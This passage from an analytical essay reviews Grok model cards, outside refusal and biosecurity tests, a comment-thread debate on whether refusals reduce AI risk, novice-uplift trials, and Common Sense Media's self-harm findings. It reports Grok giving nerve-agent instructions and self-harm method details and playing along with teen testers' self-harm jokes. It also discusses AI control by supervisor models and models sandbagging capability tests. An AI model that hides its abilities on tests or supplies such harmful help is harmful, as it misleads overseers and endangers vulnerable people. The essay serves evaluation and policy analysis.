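The next card fixed the most obvious flaw. In SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), issued under the name xAI now uses, the harmful requests range from clear to "well-hidden" intent. Grok 4.5 answered 1.1% of them and refused 96.7% to 97.9% of dangerous requests about biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company also reported a self-harm test, in which the model failed on 0.5% of prompts. The card is dated six days after the launch, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) puts at 8 July. Grok 4's card came 42 days after that model's launch.

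A month later, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reported a 100% refusal rate for dangerous biology and chemistry requests. The answer rate under the company's standard set of jailbreaks fell from 0.73% to 0.04%, but on StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, it rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. Failures on the self-harm test also rose, from 0.5% to 0.84%. That test is fairly strict, since a model fails if it refuses without directing the person to help.

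SpaceXAI's reasoning about biology has changed too. Without safeguards, Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the virology test, and the company concluded that the model's dual-use knowledge was below the safety thresholds. In 2025 the company had treated a score of 60% as a sign of strong capabilities that called for filters. The newer test may include the image questions, so the scores may not be directly comparable. The card refers to the company's safety framework for the thresholds, so the card alone doesn't show how far below them the model is.

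### Outside tests

Almost all of those numbers come from xAI, which sells the model. xAI gave outside evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20 to test its refusals, but the card doesn't include their results. Scale AI ran the radiological and nuclear test for Grok 4.6, which handled 97.9% of requests correctly.

The most detailed outside result comes from LatchBio, which tested whether Grok 4.6 could refuse dangerous biology tasks disguised as ordinary research while still completing routine work. The 46 disguised tasks had hazards hidden in places such as attached data or mislabelled files. SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that, on average, Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the disguised tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. No other model in the test scored above 50% on both.

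This is a real change from a model that recognised a nerve agent and then explained how to make it. LatchBio found that nearly all the refusals came from the model's own reasoning about the task, while the other models it tested relied mostly on separate filters. In one case Grok 4.6 refused because the cover story didn't match the attached file.

It also failed to refuse about 41% of the disguised tasks, although it refused all of SpaceXAI's own biology requests. The results are compatible because LatchBio's tasks are much harder to recognise as dangerous, but they show again how much a refusal score depends on who writes the requests. LatchBio mentions that earlier versions of Grok 4.6 did significantly worse, but it doesn't give their scores or explain what SpaceXAI changed, so some of the improvement may be specific to this kind of test.

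In July 2026, before Grok 4.6 came out, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) moved xAI from fourth place to seventh. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists xAI among the companies with failing grades; the top grade was a C+. The index grades companies on matters such as risk assessment and governance, so a model can get better at refusing while its developer's grade falls.

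The 2026 results also don't cover the product that Eleventh Hour tested. When SpaceXAI published the cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6, it was offering both models to developers and office users but had not yet added either to the consumer Grok app.

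## The dispute in the comments: do refusals make AI safer?

The argument under Eleventh Hour's post started when a commenter said it was weird that Elon Musk, who had warned about AI for years and had Dan Hendrycks as an adviser, could produce "such an obviously misaligned model". Another commenter, the thread's main sceptic, objected to the framing and asked people yet again to stop confusing the causes of existential risk with "brand safety", which roughly means keeping a product from embarrassing the company that sells it.

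### The sceptic's case

The sceptic argued that the danger of any system designed like current ones depends mainly on how capable it is. A base model is a text predictor that has not yet been trained to be an assistant, and anyone can get one to say arbitrarily hideous things. Later training makes the model more polite, but the sceptic saw no reason to think this politeness would affect whether a future version could "disempower and kill everyone". The sceptic thought the sad thing about Grok 4 was that Musk was now releasing frontier models at all.

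The sceptic described Grok's problem as saying "more ugly things". That describes the MechaHitler episode much better than it describes several pages of instructions for making a nerve agent, which could hurt people with no connection to xAI. The sceptic's argument still holds, because it concerns extinction and permanent loss of control, and nobody in the thread claimed that a chemical attack would cause either. But it leaves open whether refusals prevent smaller but still terrible disasters.

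The sceptic also suspected that refusal training might do slight harm. Some researchers hope to manage powerful models through AI control, a set of methods for getting useful work out of a model safely even if it is working against its developers. One method is to have other models supervise it. Supervision can involve reading and writing a lot of unpleasant material, so a supervisor that never refuses might be better at it. The sceptic acknowledged that a model trained never to say anything bad might instead make fewer mistakes as a supervisor, but guessed that harmlessness training is "marginally bad" for control, with an effect far smaller than that of making models bigger. Nobody in the thread produced data, though researchers should be able to test this by giving the same supervision tasks to versions of a model with and without the training.

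### Negligence or theater?

The most effective reply came from a commenter whom a later comment calls Igor. Igor accepted most of this, agreeing that raw capability matters more than whether a model will explain a nerve gas, but thought Grok's failure to refuse showed that xAI was negligent compared with other AI companies. The sceptic replied, "Ignoring safety theater is not negligence," and argued that a company can't demonstrate negligence by leaving out something that has no meaningful effect on the risk.

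That would be a good answer if xAI had left refusals out on purpose. But after the August model card, a commenter added an update that sided with Igor. xAI now said it relied on safeguards to stop people misusing Grok 4's skill in biology and chemistry. If the safeguards were ineffective, the commenter argued, xAI had failed at "a basic safety thing it tried" and either didn't understand this or was lying about it. The commenter granted that it would be a better sign for the future if xAI had called such safeguards theater, but said this was not xAI's position.

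The theater defence fails after the update, because it only works for a company that has considered refusals and judged them useless. The update doesn't affect the sceptic's main claim, since whether refusals reduce existential risk doesn't depend on what xAI thinks of them. If the sceptic is right, the update shows only that xAI fell short of its own standard.

It still matters when a company fails to meet its own standard. Any company that hopes to keep a very powerful system under control will have to test its safeguards and notice when they don't work. xAI reported near-perfect refusals, and about a week later Stein-Perlman got chemical-weapon instructions with one plain sentence. xAI failed to check its safeguards, and a company that doesn't check the easy ones probably won't check the hard ones.

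If failures are evidence about a company, though, so are improvements. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 15 plainly harmful biology requests, five times each, with a neutral system prompt. Grok 4.20 refused all 75 times. They also compared how often each model refused protein-design tasks with dangerous targets and matching tasks with harmless ones. Grok 4.20 had the largest gap of any model, although it ranked only seventh by total refusals, so it distinguished between the two kinds of task better than the models that refused more. The tasks with dangerous targets were still framed as legitimate research, so some of those refusals may have been unwelcome, but the results suggest that xAI can build a safeguard. The sceptic could consistently reply that none of this affects existential risk, but Igor's side has to give xAI some credit.

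Eleventh Hour, the tester, mostly agreed with the sceptic, writing "There is no x-risk from this, yet" (x-risk means existential risk). But the tester worried that companies such as xAI were not releasing dangerous capability evaluations, and asked how anyone would know that "Grok 8" wasn't sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests to look less capable. This worry fits the sceptic's view much better than the nerve agents do, because it is about capability. Publishing test results wouldn't settle it, because a sandbagging model would get a reassuringly low score, which the company could publish in good faith. Outsiders could at least see how hard the company had tried to draw out the model's full abilities.

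Another commenter worried that if Grok 4 caused no disaster, people who dismiss AI risk could say that a company had skipped safety testing and done nothing worse than offend some people. The commenter was unsure whether this would help or hurt SB 53, then a California bill on frontier AI. Someone else's "only solace" was the possibility of a misuse scandal that was bad, "but not too bad".

An uneventful year with Grok 4 would be a poor reason to dismiss concerns about AI safety. It could mean that few people tried to misuse the model, or that those who tried needed more than a chatbot. The sceptic would also have predicted an uneventful year, while still expecting far more capable systems to be catastrophic.

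### Does anything a company does now matter later?

A similar argument took place under Stein-Perlman's July comment that xAI had no real safety plan. A commenter with views very close to the sceptic's replied that companies shouldn't be judged by their safety frameworks and evaluations, because these seemed "pretty fake" and nearly powerless. The commenter thought it was more important to find out what regulation xAI was asking for.

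The commenter took this view because they did not believe that anything a current AI company might plausibly do had a real chance of making it safe to build and deploy systems much smarter than humans. They thought a company could still affect whether such systems were deployed in the near future, and by that measure xAI looked better than its safety record suggested. They considered Musk historically the best person at the leading labs at speaking openly about catastrophic risk. They also thought putting Grok on X might help people coordinate, although a Grok that flattered Musk would be bad for trust.

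The commenter jokingly but fairly summed up this position with a mock safety evaluation meant to cover every company: "All current models are safe. No strongly superhuman future models are safe." If this view is right, the differences between Grok 4 and its rivals in July 2025 hardly matter.

The reply in defence of Stein-Perlman's criticism was that a company affects the outcome mostly through how well it prepares for the time when its models are dangerous. The reply's writer shared some of the pessimism about frameworks but thought they gave useful hints. For instance, a company that promises to find out how robust its safeguards are has thought about the problem, unlike one that promises to keep adding safeguards until its model's test scores look safe. It is also a bad sign if a company calls a model safe on the basis of terrible tests, or never explains why it thinks the model is safe.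 The writer wasn't worried about harm from the models of the day, and was looking for evidence on whether companies notice warning signs and stay honest when it makes them look bad.

The other commenter agreed that this honesty was what to look for, and said a framework can help by making the risks common knowledge. But the commenter thought many frameworks were "active safety washing", written to confuse people about the danger, and that publishing nothing does less harm than publishing propaganda. The commenter also said that no company's framework at that time committed it to stopping if the risks got too high.

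xAI's next steps gave both sides some evidence. In August it promised a low answer rate on a fixed set of questions, which is the worse kind of promise, and it tested some jailbreaks but reported no red-teaming of its safeguards. Outsiders could learn something about xAI from that. Because the framework set a limit on lying, Stein-Perlman could also show that xAI had exceeded it. But a reader who trusted the model card would have had far too much confidence in Grok 4's refusals.

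They agreed that breaking promises was bad. The commenter who thought frameworks were powerless wrote that keeping commitments "really matters" even when the promised actions don't, and that xAI had messed up "pretty badly" by missing its deadline. This concession is significant because a company that wants others to believe it will stop at some dangerous point needs a reputation for keeping its word, which is easier to build on small promises.

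The rest of the disagreement was about the premise, which Grok 4's refusals could not settle. The defender of frameworks rejected the premise and therefore cared about modest differences in how well companies prepare. The other commenter was "not overwhelmingly confident" either, and named control as the only real candidate for something useful a company could do.

### How much the answers help a novice

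Stein-Perlman himself considers misuse through a company's own products a relatively small problem. In his September critique of xAI, he argued that a safeguard matters only to the extent that the model offers more than people can already get from openly released models, stolen models or models with weak safeguards. He thought developers largely know how to prevent such misuse, and he expected everyone to notice that it was serious before it became catastrophic. Companies could then, at worst, stop offering the models widely.

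The RefusalBench results support the first part of this argument. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B each refused only one of the 75 plainly harmful requests. Someone Grok refuses can try one of those models instead, although it may be less capable. His last point depends on a warning coming in time, and there would be none if an attacker succeeded on the first attempt.

The largest public laboratory study of how much chatbots help novices with biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, which covers the whole period from Grok 4's launch to the release of its model card. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants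 worked without guidance on tasks that modelled the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The people assessing the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on some other measures. More of them succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

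The trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds of finishing with AI. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people finished that the study lost most of its power to detect a difference. They calculated that a study like this would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

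The models in the trial had their safety classifiers switched off, which is the most useful detail for the argument about Grok. The trial therefore measured something close to the help a filter is meant to prevent, and found that it was probably modest for novices in mid-2025. However, none of the models came from xAI, and none of the tasks involved chemical weapons or drugs. The participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder. They were mostly undergraduates with no ill intent and four hours of training in using AI, and a determined person might get more out of a model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

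Results were very different for work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours to work on difficult biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of the models. The study was smaller, with 57 participants, and it measured only their answers, not anything they made.

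In the same study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information from models made by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others, despite the safeguards. Those models may still have been less open than Grok 4, because a research question is easier to justify than a bare request for a weapon. But the finding suggests that Grok 4's launch added less to what a patient person could find out than Eleventh Hour's results seem to imply.

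In a review of this research, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, conclude that AI mostly helps with digital work and that hands-on skill remains a substantial barrier. They also describe a later analysis, which argues that people overstate this barrier and that current models can accurately guide a user through recreating a live virus. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. If so, trials on novices leave out the people a developer should worry about most.

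Newer models need newer trials, and there are few good ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026 by the AI developer Reflection, describes a small study of whether Reflection's model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than a rival model, Kimi K3, did. The study involved no laboratory work. The company concluded that neither model offers material help, citing the small sample and a significant outlier. Those limitations make the result uncertain, so they can't show that the help is small.

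This gives the sceptic a decent case about weapons in mid-2025. The safeguards may still have been useful, because even a small increase in the number of people who succeed would matter if one success could kill thousands. The sceptic's case also gets weaker as models improve, and a company would need to have working safeguards by then.

### Self-harm

Those trials don't apply to self-harm, which requires no laboratory skill. The tester, Eleventh Hour, thought self-harm was the most relevant danger at the time, and wrote in the comments that vulnerable users could trivially get instructions or encouragement and that resistance to jailbreaks would at least add "some friction". Friction matters more here than with weapons, because a person in a crisis may give up at a small obstacle that wouldn't stop someone who had been planning an attack for months.

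When Eleventh Hour asked about self-harm instructions, the sceptic requested an example. After looking at it, the sceptic was glad that Grok had answered "straightforwardly" instead of applying its sense of moral propriety, and didn't see anyone being seriously harmed by those instructions. Eleventh Hour replied that other wordings led to similar answers, especially late in a conversation. Eleventh Hour also considered constructing a chat with a user who was clearly in crisis, but wasn't sure how relevant it would be. That would have been the most relevant test, because an isolated question in a tester's account can't show how Grok responds to a person who is already in trouble.

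Common Sense Media, which rates technology for families, tried something closer to this from November 2025 to January 2026. It tested Grok with accounts set up as teenagers aged 13 to 17, using the app, the website and Grok's account on X, and avoided sophisticated jailbreaks. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "unacceptable".

They found that Grok responded appropriately only to the most explicit statements about self-harm. When a tester treated the subject as a joke, Grok went along with it, asked nothing about the person's safety and didn't mention a crisis line. When a tester described hearing voices, it offered an elaborate theory about government surveillance. It also supported testers who said they didn't want to talk to an adult. When asked about methods of self-harm, it gave specific information. By then xAI had said that its filters covered self-harm. The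 request in Eleventh Hour's post had never mentioned suicide either, so Grok's failure to recognize what users imply but don't state seems to have continued after the August safeguards.

Common Sense Media gives examples, not rates, so its findings don't show how often Grok failed. It doesn't compare Grok side by side with other chatbots, which it also considers bad at noticing warning signs. And since the users were testers, the findings can't show that Grok harmed anyone. But they are much better evidence on this question than the single example the sceptic looked at.

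The sceptic defended Grok's answer by arguing that "maximizing helpfulness" was marginally good. Most of the failures the testers describe aren't cases where Grok should have refused to talk. A teenager who jokes about self-harm hasn't asked for anything a model could refuse, and a helpful reply would be to ask whether they are all right.
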